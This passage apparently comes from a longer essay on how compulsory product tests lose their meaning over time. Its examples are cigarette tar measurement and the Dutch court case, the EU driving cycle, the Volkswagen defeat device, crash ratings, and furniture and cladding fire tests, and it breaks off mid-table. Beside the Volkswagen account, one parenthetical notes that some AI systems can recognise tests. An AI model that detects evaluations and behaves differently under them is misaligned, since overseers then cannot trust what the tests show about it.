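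Similar evidence had existed for decades. In 1975 a Philip Morris researcher found that Marlboro smokers took larger puffs from Marlboro Lights and got no less smoke from them, but the company did not publish this result. In 1980 Lynn Kozlowski and colleagues described smokers blocking the ventilation holes in filters, and in 1983 Neal Benowitz and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that smokers of low-yield cigarettes did not consume less nicotine.

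The FTC withdrew its guidance in November 2008, 25 years after the Benowitz study. One reason it gave in its notice was smokers' tendency "to take bigger, deeper, or more frequent puffs" (quoted in OHS Online, *Guidance Allowing 'FTC Method' Claims for Cigarettes Rescinded*, 2008). When it proposed the withdrawal, the FTC had said the figures were not meaningful even for comparing brands, and that changes in cigarette design had made compensation easier. The agency did not endorse a replacement machine method.

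### The Dutch case against the ISO method

The European Union still limits each cigarette to 10 mg of tar, 1 mg of nicotine and 10 mg of carbon monoxide, measured with ISO methods that leave the filter's ventilation holes open. European lawmakers adopted this way of measuring tar with the first EU tar limit in 1990, after researchers had published its main flaw.

In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation and 14 other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority, the NVWA, to enforce the emission limits against filter cigarettes. Tests by a Dutch public health institute had found emissions above the limits when the filter holes were covered, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Ruling Could Impact EU Smoke Measurement* (2022). Nieuws.nl's *College wijst strengere meetmethode sjoemelsigaretten af* (2026) cites research by the institute in which smokers, at the extreme, took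 in more than fifteen times as much as the official method indicates. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, on the campaign site TabakNee, puts the average at two to three times.

The NVWA refused because it believed the law allowed no other method, and the foundation went to court in Rotterdam. The Rotterdam judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, for guidance. In 2022 it ruled in case C-160/20 that the ISO method was valid and binding on manufacturers (summarised in the court's *Filter cigarettes*, 2022). But the EU had never published the standards in its Official Journal, so they did not bind the public generally.

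The Rotterdam court concluded that the standards could not be enforced against the foundation. It also found that the method conflicted with the EU directive by taking too little account of covered holes, and it ordered the NVWA to act. According to Génération sans tabac's *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements*, the authorities worried that countries could apply the limits differently without a common European alternative. The NVWA, the health ministry, the tobacco companies and the foundation itself all appealed.

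The appeal led to a second European judgment in April 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that people must have free access to standards that a health law relies on. However, everyone in this case had been able to read them, so the foundation could not insist on another method. On 13 October 2026 the Dutch appeals tribunal overturned the Rotterdam ruling. Blik op nieuws' *NVWA hoeft toch niet handhavend op te treden tegen verkoop filtersigaretten* reports that the tribunal's decision is final.

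The foundation lost over which method the law requires, not over whether that method reflects how people smoke. Any change must now come from the EU institutions, and the European Commission already has the power to adapt the methods to new science, according to Génération sans tabac's *Cigarette emissions* (2026). The Commission planned to propose new tobacco legislation in 2026, but a spokesperson would not confirm a December date, according to Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*.

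Changing the method would also mean reconsidering the limits. If the EU tested cigarettes with the filter holes covered and kept the limit at 10 mg of tar, many cigarettes now on sale would become illegal. If it raised the limit to match the new readings, it would appear to allow more tar. An intense method also wouldn't necessarily show which brand is safer, because the machine doesn't adjust its puffing as people do.

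The replacement lag in the EU is 43 years so far, counting from the Benowitz study. If the intense method counts as better, lock-in can explain between 8 and 26 of those years, depending on whether the count starts in 2018, when ISO published its own intense method, or in 2000, when Canada adopted one.

### The European driving cycle

Laboratories test car emissions on rollers, with a driver following a line on a screen that shows the required speed. For many years Europe used the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). It began with 780 seconds of city driving, based on a pattern from 1970. Regulators added the remaining 400 seconds, at higher speeds, around 1990. The car covered 11 km at an average of about 34 km/h and stood still for almost a quarter of the time. In the city part, it took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, far longer than most drivers take.

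The rules also left room for favourable choices:

- **Speed:** The car could be up to 2 km/h above or below the line. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, so driving at 48 km/h instead of 50 cuts it by about 8%.
- **Weight:** Laboratories set the rollers for weight in steps. A car of 1,300 kg counted as 1,250 kg, but one of 1,310 kg counted as 1,360 kg, so removing a few kilograms could be very worthwhile.
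- **Declared value:** A carmaker could declare carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions below the measured value, as long as the measurement was no more than 4% higher. A car that measured 104 grams per kilometre could have an official figure of 100.
- **Equipment:** The air conditioning stayed off, and the battery could start fully charged, which spared the engine some of the work of generating electricity.

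The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared official CO₂ figures with fuel use reported by drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. Burning a litre of fuel always releases about the same amount of CO₂, so fuel records are enough to calculate emissions. The figures below come from successive ICCT reports, which added new data and sometimes revised earlier estimates by a point or so.

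| Year of new cars | Road CO₂ above the official figure |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 8% |
| 2011 | about 25% |
| 2013 | 38% |
| 2014 | 40% |
| 2015 | 42% |
| 2016 | 42% |
| 2017 | 39% |

Official average CO2 emissions for new cars in the EU fell 30%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to 118.5 in 2017. Adjusted for the gap between laboratory and road results, emissions fell only 10%, from about 184 grams to 165. About two-thirds of the laboratory improvement therefore did not occur on the road.

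Some technologies gave real savings that the test cycle exaggerated. Stop-start systems, for example, switch off the engine when the car stops. This saves fuel in city traffic, but the saving is larger in a test where the car is stationary for a quarter of the time than on a typical longer drive.

### Legal tuning and Volkswagen's software

Carmakers could create most of the CO₂ gap without breaking the law. They could choose the lightest weight step, prepare the car carefully and set the gearbox to suit the cycle's gentle accelerations. The car might behave exactly the same way whenever a customer drove it at those speeds.

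Volkswagen did something different. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. During the test, the software fully activated the controls on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. On the road it reduced them. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of using an illegal "defeat device", and said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. (Some AI systems can also recognise tests.)

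The discovery began when researchers at West Virginia University, funded by the ICCT, tested three diesel cars on the road with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the NOx limit, although they met it in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed near or below the limit, which showed that a diesel could do so outside the laboratory.

The line between tuning and cheating is sometimes less clear. Several carmakers reduced their NOx controls in cold or hot weather, saying this protected the engine. In July 2022 the EU's highest court considered Volkswagen software that kept one control fully active only between 15 and 33 °C. European laboratories ran the test at 20 to 30 °C, but much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for much of the year. The court held that the software was a defeat device, even though it responded to temperature rather than detecting a test.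 EU law allows narrow exceptions, such as preventing sudden engine damage, but the court said they cannot cover a device that operates for most of the year.

### A new cycle and tests on the road

In 1998, long before the scandal, Per Kågeson described how carmakers could use electronic engine controls to beat the NEDC. A United Nations group completed a replacement, the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in 2014, and the EU required it for all new cars from September 2018. Lock-in can explain about the last four of the 20 years between Kågeson's criticism and the EU requirement.

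The WLTP lasts 30 minutes instead of 20, covers 23 km and reaches 131 km/h. The car stands still for only about 13% of it. Laboratories must also use a more exact weight that includes optional equipment, so carmakers gain less from small weight reductions near a threshold.

The EU added a road test for pollutants in 2017. A car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes of city, rural and motorway driving, and its NOx emissions must stay within a set multiple of the laboratory limit. Traffic and weather make each trip different, so results are less repeatable than in the laboratory. Regulators allowed for this by initially setting the multiple at 2.1, which they later lowered. The road test has no CO₂ limit, so it does little to directly close the gap between laboratory and real-world fuel consumption.

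The WLTP reduced the CO₂ gap, but the gap soon began to grow again. Using German drivers' fuel records, the ICCT found a gap of about 8% for new cars in 2018 and 14% in 2022. Tuning may not explain the whole increase, because carmakers' later CO₂ targets depended on their early WLTP results, which gave them a reason to declare high figures at first.

New cars now also carry meters that record their fuel consumption on the road. The European Commission's first report on this data, published in 2024, covered cars registered in 2021 and found gaps of about 24% for petrol and 18% for diesel. These gaps are larger than the German figures, possibly because people who keep fuel records drive more economically.

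Plug-in hybrids, which have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge, do much worse. The campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that hybrids registered in 2023 emitted nearly five times their official CO₂. Regulators had based the official figure on the assumption that owners would drive 84% of the distance on electricity, but the share estimated from meter readings was 27%. The EU is lowering the assumed share in stages, starting with new models in 2025.

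### How a test becomes less representative after adoption

Before a test is compulsory, a good result usually reflects a good product, because manufacturers have little reason to design for the test. A car with low fuel use in the laboratory, for example, probably has an efficient engine. Once taxes, fines or sales depend on the reading, engineers look for the cheapest way to improve it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down when governments use them for control.

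Suppose an engineer has to cut a car's official CO₂ by 14 grams per kilometre and has three options:

| Change | Cost per car | Cut in the test | Cut on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the gearbox for the test speeds | €10 | 8 g | 1 g |
| Add a stop-start system | €150 | 6 g | 3 g |
| Make the body lighter | €600 | 10 g | 10 g |

The first two changes together meet the target for €160 but save only 4 grams on the road, so the test can become misleading without the engineer deceiving anyone. Saving 14 grams on the road would take all three changes and cost €760. A company that made the lighter body anyway would have to charge more than a competitor with the same official result.

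Tightly controlled laboratory conditions make designing for the test more rewarding. If every laboratory uses the same speeds at each point in the test, a gearbox setting that saves 8 grams will do so every time. If the speeds varied unpredictably, the saving would be smaller and less certain. Crash tests with fixed speeds and impact points can encourage similar tuning.

Cigarettes have an additional problem because smokers react to the design. A smoker who gets too little nicotine puffs harder, but a driver doesn't usually drive faster because a car did well in the laboratory. Adding more varied puffs to the smoking machine's programme would not reproduce this reaction.

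The economists Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee found that buyers may gain on balance from tuning, because carmakers that comply cheaply can charge less. But the purpose of a CO₂ limit is to reduce emissions, and tuning leaves emissions on the road unchanged.

### Telling tuning from real improvement

A gap between fuel use in the laboratory and on the road does not by itself prove that a car was tuned to the test. The NEDC was gentler than normal driving from the start, so even a car designed without regard to it would have used more fuel on the road. If that were the only cause, the gap should have stayed fairly stable. A gap that grows from one model year to the next is stronger evidence of tuning, especially if the test and the way people drive have hardly changed.

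Timing can also help show whether designing cars around the test widened the gap between laboratory and on-road fuel use. The gap grew much faster after the EU adopted binding CO₂ targets for new cars in 2009. Heavier traffic or more use of air conditioning could explain some of this growth, but these changes would also raise the fuel use of older cars. Researchers can check for that by following the same models for several years.

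Investigators can also change a condition that shouldn't matter much. After the Volkswagen scandal, German authorities tested 53 diesel models, running some tests with a warm engine or at speeds 10% higher than in the official cycle. A warm engine normally makes emissions easier to control, so a large rise in NOx during a warm run suggests that the controls depend on the details of the official test. Such a rise gives investigators a reason to examine the controls, but it doesn't prove cheating, because a control may switch off for a legitimate technical reason. Investigators can check cigarettes just as simply by covering the holes in the filter.

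Measurements in real use are the most direct evidence, provided they don't rely on the same assumptions as the test. Saliva cotinine tests and fuel meters in cars both meet this condition. If the laboratory reading and the real-use measurement both fall by 30%, the improvement is probably genuine, even if their exact levels differ. But a new car model may have no real-use records for a year or more, and nicotine measurements don't show how many smokers will eventually get cancer.

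## Do crash ratings escape lock-in by changing their tests?

Crash ratings show buyers how well new cars protect people, usually in tests harder than those required by law. The organisations that publish them can change a test without amending a law, so their tests should be less prone to lock-in than those in federal standards. IIHS, Euro NCAP and NHTSA have used this freedom to very different degrees.

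### How a rating differs from a legal minimum

A carmaker must certify that a model meets US safety standards before selling it, and the model can be sold whether it passes barely or easily. Crash ratings grade cars on a scale. NHTSA awards one to five stars, and IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005) found that many carmakers advertised their five-star results, and that publications such as *Consumer Reports* spread the ratings more widely than NHTSA did.

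A rating body can introduce a test that most cars fail, because a bad grade doesn't take a car off the market. A regulator, by contrast, usually has to give manufacturers years to comply. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) calls the star programme "a consumer information program, not a compliance program". When NHTSA added forward collision warning to the programme in 2011, about 6% of vehicles had a system that met the agency's criteria. By 2023, 92% did.

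A rating test can still closely resemble the legal test. When GAO reviewed the star ratings, NHTSA's frontal and side rating crashes were the legal tests run 5 mph faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car has 36% more of it at 35 mph than at 30, but engineers were still designing for the same kind of crash.

### The small overlap test

IIHS began rating cars in 1995 with its moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Carmakers learned to do well in it, and eventually almost every new model earned a good rating. IIHS researchers then studied the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars. About a quarter were small overlap crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree. The impact largely misses the main energy-absorbing structure at the front, so the passenger compartment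 takes much more of the force.

In 2012 IIHS introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. It first tested 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury models. According to Claims Journal (2012), two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. Those rated poor included the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4.

Carmakers responded quickly. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating. Most often, they strengthened the passenger compartment, sometimes with a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal.

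### The unprotected passenger

IIHS had tested only the driver's side, because every car has a driver but the passenger seat is often empty. In 2016 it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs, all with good ratings for driver protection. "Intrusion" in the table is how far the crash pushed the car's structure into the passenger compartment.

| Model | Passenger-side result | Compared with the driver's side |
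|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Same structure, but the dummy's head slid between the air bags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion, and the pillar holding the door tore off |
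| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Some of these differences had innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals brace the driver's side, and the differences for the Tucson and CR-V were small enough to be normal variation between tests. But the RAV4 and Rogue had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Forester and CX-5 looked symmetrical, so an inspector could not have found the weakness without a crash test.

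IIHS also ran the older moderate overlap test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller explained that carmakers sell many models in countries that drive on the left, where the driver sits on the right and moderate overlap tests hit that side. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. These results are good evidence that the choice of test side caused much of the RAV4's weakness, although the small overlap crash is also harder on the structure and may have exposed differences that the older test could not.

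The carmakers had a partial defence because IIHS had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and buyers had no way of knowing that a good rating applied only to the driver's seat.

IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017, a year after reporting the flaw. The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018) describes a poor result for the Ford Escape, which Ford had reinforced only on the driver's side the year before. By 2023, almost every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. By comparison, the 1998 US bicycle helmet rule still has no rotation test.

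### Do better ratings mean fewer deaths?

IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares drivers in frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020, adjusting for the driver's characteristics and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable vehicles and 5% for marginal ones, but the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

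These figures cover all frontal crashes because small overlap crashes could not be identified from the crash records. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the new designs helped only in those crashes, a 12% reduction in deaths overall would mean a 48% reduction in deaths from small overlap crashes.

Other IIHS ratings also predict real crash outcomes. In side crashes, drivers of good-rated vehicles had a 70% lower risk of death than drivers of poor-rated ones. Before IIHS began rating roofs in 2009, its researchers had found that stronger roofs were associated with fewer fatal or incapacitating injuries in rollovers. An increase in roof strength equal to the vehicle's weight was associated with 22% fewer of these injuries in cars and 34% fewer in midsize SUVs.

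Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that improvements in its front, side and roof tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test and year, they calculated:

lives saved = D × E × (g − g₀) ÷ (1 − E × g)

Here D is the number of deaths that year, E is the reduction in the death rate in good-rated vehicles, g is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating, and g₀ is that share when the test began. Suppose 1,000 people die, E is 20%, and the share of good vehicles has risen from 10% to 60%. The estimate is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.88, or about 114 lives saved. Dividing by 0.88 adjusts for the good vehicles already on the road, without which more than 1,000 people would have died.

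The total depends heavily on E, which mostly comes from unadjusted death rates. If careful drivers tend to buy good-rated vehicles, the total includes some lives saved by their caution rather than by the cars. Seat belt use was higher in good-rated vehicles, and calculating the effect separately for belted and unbelted people reduced the estimate from 52,937 to 48,352. Federal standards and NHTSA's ratings were also improving cars during these years, and IIHS was evaluating its own programme. Earlier studies that adjusted for more factors found broadly similar effects, so a large benefit is credible, though the exact number isn't reliable.

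There is much less evidence for the passenger-side test. Schumacher and colleagues attribute only about 185 saved lives to it, and a good rating reduced the death rate of belted occupants by 3%.

### When almost every car gets five stars

A crash rating becomes less useful as cars improve. More than 95% of NHTSA's star-rating crash tests in 2004 resulted in four or five stars. Cars with serious weaknesses could also earn high ratings. Of 27 vehicles that IIHS rated poor in its side test, GAO found that 21 had four or five stars from NHTSA for side impacts. NHTSA's side test used a barrier about the height of a compact car and left head injuries out of the star calculation. IIHS used a taller barrier, shaped like the front of an SUV, and measured head injuries.

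NHTSA made the ratings harder for model year 2011. According to *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010), only two of the first 33 models earned five stars overall. But 28 earned four, two earned three and one earned two. A simple way to judge how much a rating helps buyers is to pick two cars at random and see how often their ratings differ:

| Rating | Largest group | Pairs of cars with different ratings |
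|---|---|---|
| First IIHS small overlap results, 2012 | 36% marginal and 36% poor | 76% |
| First revised US stars, model year 2011 | 85% four stars | 28% |
| US stars, model year 2020 | 73% five stars | At least 39% |

The 2020 figures come from Hickey (2021), who reports that 73% of 353 tested cars had five stars. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that the 2011 revision mostly shifted the most common rating from five stars to four without spreading the ratings out. The revision still gave carmakers an incentive to improve, since a four-star car, unlike a five-star one, could earn another star.

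By 2019, 98% of tested vehicles had four or five stars for crashworthiness, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019). The Consumer Federation of America (2019) called this "starflation". Its guide, *The Car Book*, used NHTSA's crash data to rank the same cars from 1 to 10, so the measurements still contained much of the useful information.

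IIHS has the same problem. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* found that all the measurements studied still predicted drivers' risk of death, even though, on most measurements, at least 75% of the vehicles were already within the limit for a good rating. A stricter limit or a harder crash could therefore still separate safer cars from less safe ones. Fewer than half of the vehicles earned a good rating for intrusion at the pillar between the front and rear doors, where 10 cm less intrusion was associated with a 30% lower risk of death.

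### How often the tests change

IIHS has updated both of its older crash tests. In 2021 it introduced a side test with a heavier barrier that strikes at 37 mph instead of 31. The higher speed alone adds 42% to the barrier's energy. The following year it added a small female dummy behind the driver in the moderate overlap test, because carmakers had improved protection in the front seats more than in the back. The Nissan Kicks initially earned a poor rating in this test, but IIHS (2026) rated it good after Nissan changed the rear seat belts. IIHS also drops tests that have served their purpose. In 2022 it dropped the roof test, in which almost every vehicle earned a good rating.

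Euro NCAP made its largest revision since 2009 this year. It now gives separate scores for safe driving, avoiding crashes, protecting people in a crash and helping them afterwards (Euro NCAP, 2025). A car must reach a minimum in each to earn a given number of stars. Sled tests and computer simulations cover a wider range of body sizes than the crash dummies alone. Electric door handles must still work after an impact. Euro NCAP now plans to update its protocols every three years, so carmakers can expect a revision without anyone first having to prove that the old test has failed.

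The US star ratings have changed much more slowly. NHTSA usually publishes proposed changes for comment, much as it does for a regulation. Vice's *Unsafe at Many Speeds* argues that this process is unlikely to finish within one presidential term, so the next administration can undo it. In late 2024 NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies from model year 2026, but it postponed the changes by a year after carmakers asked for more time. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* announced in September 2026 that 102 models had passed the pedestrian tests. Rating programmes in Europe, Australia and Japan were already testing pedestrian protection when GAO compared them in 2005.

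More delays are likely. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing its updated crash ratings by two years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). It also proposed dropping a test of whether side air bags injure people who sit too close to them, because the results were hard to reproduce and had not been shown to match injuries on the road.

| Test or rating | Introduced | Next major change | Interval |
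|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS frontal rating | 1995 | Small overlap test added, 2012 | 17 years |
| IIHS side test | 2003 | Harder test, 2021 | 18 years |
| Euro NCAP overall rating | 2009 | New rating system, 2026 | 17 years |
| US frontal rating | 1979 | Model year 2011 | About 31 years |
| US bicycle helmet rule | 1998 | None | 28 years so far |
| US hearing protector label | 1979 | None | 47 years so far |

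The intervals for IIHS and Euro NCAP are shorter than those for the two US regulations, but still not short. They exclude smaller changes, such as Euro NCAP's adoption of the THOR dummy in 2020. The star ratings programme has changed almost as little as a regulation, even though no car has to pass its tests.

Legal tests for cars change too, but they take longer to affect every new model. NHTSA proposed stronger side-impact requirements in 2004, completed the rule in 2007 and gave carmakers until model year 2015 to comply fully. Automatic emergency braking entered the star programme for model year 2018. A stricter legal requirement was due in September 2029, but *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA now wants to delay it until September 2031. Once in force, the requirement will also cover cars whose makers don't care about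 ratings.

### Old dummies, costs and new kinds of tuning

A new crash test can still use an old dummy. The small overlap test of 2012 put the average-male Hybrid III in the driver's seat, and IIHS prefers to keep its existing dummies because it has decades of results from them. IIHS depends less on the dummy because it also measures intrusion into the cabin, which is dangerous to occupants of any size. But measuring intrusion can't show whether a seat belt presses too hard on a particular person's chest.

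Carmakers also help shape the tests. In 2005 GAO reported that industry representatives took part in subgroups of Euro NCAP's technical working groups. In Japan, a committee that included carmakers had to approve changes to the ratings by consensus. Industry engineers know which procedures are practical, but they also have reasons to prefer tests that suit their cars. In the United States, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and suppliers, has published proposals for the star ratings.

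Some of the industry's objections to rapid change are reasonable. When the Alliance asked for the delay in 2025, NHTSA had not published the procedures for its pedestrian tests. A carmaker that redesigned a bonnet and tested it might have had to repeat the work once the final procedure appeared. New tests also require equipment and laboratory time. A fixed timetable like Euro NCAP's makes these costs easier to plan for, if the final procedures appear well before the tests begin.

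Frequent revisions make it harder to compare cars over time. When the US revised its star ratings in 2011, no model's frontal or side score went up and many went down, although the cars had not become less safe. Someone choosing between a used five-star car from 2010 and a four-star car from 2011 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the ratings show the older car is safer. Rating bodies could help by running both the old and new tests on some models, but this would add to the cost.

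Every new test also gives engineers a new target. Nissan's improved rear belts probably protect many passengers, but the test that prompted them uses one small dummy in one type of crash. Euro NCAP's wider range of body sizes and its new checks on real roads should make such narrow tuning harder. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes that EU law has required speed-limit assistance in new types of vehicle since 2022, but that Euro NCAP will now check on ordinary roads whether the system gives the driver the right limit.

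Carmakers can also improve a car's score in ways that put people outside it at greater risk. Heavy vehicles have more energy to absorb when they hit a fixed barrier, and some experts told GAO that carmakers had made the fronts of large vehicles stiffer to improve their scores. A stiff front can protect the vehicle's occupants while doing more damage to a smaller car. Several carmakers agreed with IIHS to match the height of large vehicles' front structures to those of small cars by September 2009, but a test against a fixed barrier would not have shown whether this worked.

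## Do codified tests crowd out better methods?

Manufacturers and laboratories have less reason to pay for a new test when the law requires an old one. A codified test crowds out better methods if people develop or use them less than they would without the rule. Crowding out differs from lock-in, because an old test can stay compulsory without discouraging anyone from using a better one. US regulations still rely on the Hybrid III dummy, for example, but carmakers that want a Euro NCAP rating also have to consider how their cars perform with the more lifelike THOR dummy.

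Suppose 10 of 100 furniture makers burn whole chairs to check their designs, although the law requires only a test of the foam. If 30 would have burned whole chairs without the law, it has crowded out whole-chair testing at 20 of them. If only 5 would have, the law has led 5 more to do it, perhaps by creating a market for fire laboratories. Researchers can count the makers that burn whole chairs now, but they have to estimate how many would have done so without the law.

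### Why crowding out is hard to show

One way to estimate whether codified tests crowd out better methods is to compare places with and without a rule, but manufacturers often sell one design everywhere, so a strict rule in one state changes products in the others. Comparing the years before and after a rule is also flawed, because cheaper sensors and computers improve test methods whatever the law requires.

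Case histories are also a biased sample, because historians and public inquiries mostly study tests that proved inadequate. Suppose regulators use 1,000 tests and 50 of them have become inadequate. If researchers write about 40 of those 50 and only 10 of the other 950, then 80% of the published cases involve inadequate tests, although only 5% of all the tests are inadequate.

### What studies of innovation found

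Economists have studied the broader question of whether standards and regulations make companies more or less innovative. In *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017) analysed the German part of the Community Innovation Survey, a questionnaire for companies. They measured innovation efficiency, which is roughly what a company gets for its spending on innovation.

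| Market | Formal standards | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| High uncertainty | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

Blind and colleagues based their argument on the risks that regulators know less about a market than the companies in it and that companies shape rules to suit themselves. The survey shows an association, which other differences between companies that face many rules and those that face few may explain.

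Other research is also mixed. Foucart and Li note in *Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation* that studies of whole economies and industries generally link standards to growth, but that the evidence for individual companies is less clear. Companies can also learn from the technical knowledge and descriptions of good practice in standards. Blind argues in a working paper for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that standards promote innovation under certain conditions, such as an open process for writing them.

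Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen had a clearer comparison in France, where many labour regulations apply only to companies with at least 50 employees. They found that companies just below the threshold were less likely to innovate, and estimated that the regulations reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%. Product tests rarely have such a threshold because they usually apply to every seller.

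These studies provide little evidence about test methods. Many do not distinguish standards from regulations, and a compulsory test is often both, since regulations can cite a standard. They also count new products rather than new tests. A chemical company that invented an additive to help foam pass a flammability test would count as innovative even if the furniture became no safer.

### California's test of bare foam

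In 1975 California began to enforce Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117), a flammability test for the filling of upholstered furniture. In its best-known part, a technician held a small flame to a strip of bare foam for 12 seconds. To pass, the foam had to stop burning within seconds and char no more than 6 inches on average.

The bulletin did not require flame retardants, but adding them to the foam was a cheap way to pass its test. Many manufacturers sold the same furniture across the country, so the chemicals spread far beyond California. In 2012 Heather Stapleton and colleagues reported that 85% of the 102 American couches they sampled contained flame retardants. PentaBDE, one of the most common flame retardants, accumulates in the body, and its only US manufacturer stopped making it at the end of 2004.

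Flame retardants also escape from the foam. Chemical Insights' *Research on Chemical Exposure and Flammability Risks* (2022) describes tests in which researchers simulated a person sitting in a chair inside a sealed chamber. They found flame retardant from a treated chair in the air, in dust and in samples used to estimate transfer to skin. Skin contact was the largest source of exposure they measured.

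In a real fire, a flame usually reaches the fabric before the foam. The burning fabric then exposes the foam to much more heat than the small flame in TB 117 does. Researchers were already burning whole chairs in the 1970s. Babrauskas's *Full-Scale Burning Behavior of Upholstered Chairs* reported experiments with different ventilation and ignition sources, including a burning wastebasket. In 1983 he reported that fabric-covered chairs with TB 117 foam burned about as fiercely as those with untreated foam.

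A larger experiment for CPSC compared retardants with fire barriers, which are protective sheets between the fabric and the foam. *Upholstered Furniture Full Scale Chair Tests* (Mehta, 2012) describes 64 chairs, four for each of the 16 combinations of four cotton fabrics, treated or untreated foam, and a barrier or none. Technicians applied a butane flame to the crevice between the seat and back for 70 seconds and measured how fast each chair gave off heat.

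Chairs with a barrier took 3.3 times as long to reach their first peak of heat, and the peak was generally lower. The type of foam changed the peak by only 7%, which Mehta considered too small to matter in practice. The barrier barely lowered the peak for chairs with heavy denim covers. The experiment used only one kind of barrier, so other materials might behave differently.

Flame retardants can work in larger doses. In a 1988 government study that the industry often cited, people would have had more than 15 times as long to escape from a room with heavily treated products as from one with untreated products. Babrauskas, who led the study, later objected that ordinary furniture contained much less retardant.

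### Did TB 117 hold back better furniture?

TB 117 discouraged barriers because it tested the foam separately. A manufacturer that paid for a barrier still had to use foam that passed, so the barrier added cost without helping the product pass the test. This probably reduced the use of a better design in California.

The rule did not stop researchers from developing better tests. California introduced a whole-chair fire test, TB 133, for furniture in public buildings such as prisons and hospitals. According to CPSC's *FY14 Chair Study Memos*, the agency later had 96 more chairs built to evaluate five barriers. Most other states had no compulsory flammability test for home furniture, yet they didn't adopt a whole-chair test for it either. Cost may explain this better than crowding out, because a manufacturer with hundreds of fabrics can't afford to burn a chair in each.

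In 2013 California replaced TB 117's open-flame test with a smoulder test, which became compulsory in 2015. A technician places a lit cigarette on a small mock-up of a seat, and manufacturers can usually pass without flame retardants. Cigarettes were the more important hazard, since CPSC found that smoking materials still caused more deaths from furniture fires than any other ignition source. Deaths from small open flames had stayed fairly constant nationally since 1980, although national figures don't isolate TB 117's effect in California.

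California replaced its test about 32 years after Babrauskas's 1983 results. The furniture industry had run a voluntary programme of cigarette tests since the late 1970s, so the kind of test California eventually chose was available throughout.

The new test has a similar weakness to the old one. CPSC staff objected in *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016) that small tests of this kind had not been shown to predict how real furniture with smoulder-prone fabric performs. They had found the same problem with a small-scale test that the agency proposed in 2008. Congress nevertheless made California's smoulder test a national requirement from June 2021. The change removed the main reason for using flame retardants.

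### Class 0 and the warnings before Grenfell

In a more serious case, British building rules from 1965 used a rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of walls on tall buildings. A material could earn it through two small laboratory tests. One measured how much heat a specimen gave off. The other was for comparing the linings of indoor walls and ceilings. In it, a hot panel heated one end of a specimen, and flames could spread no more than 165 mm along it in ten minutes.

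A product could be rated Class 0 and still be combustible. Aluminium composite material (ACM) has two thin sheets of metal around a core, which can be polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The metal can protect the core in a small test but fail to do so in a large fire.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) sets out what the government and its fire researchers learned. The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, did most of the research.

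| Year | Evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Fire spreads up the 11-storey Knowsley Heights, which has Class 0 cladding | Stronger guidance on barriers inside wall cavities, and Class 0 on both sides of panels |
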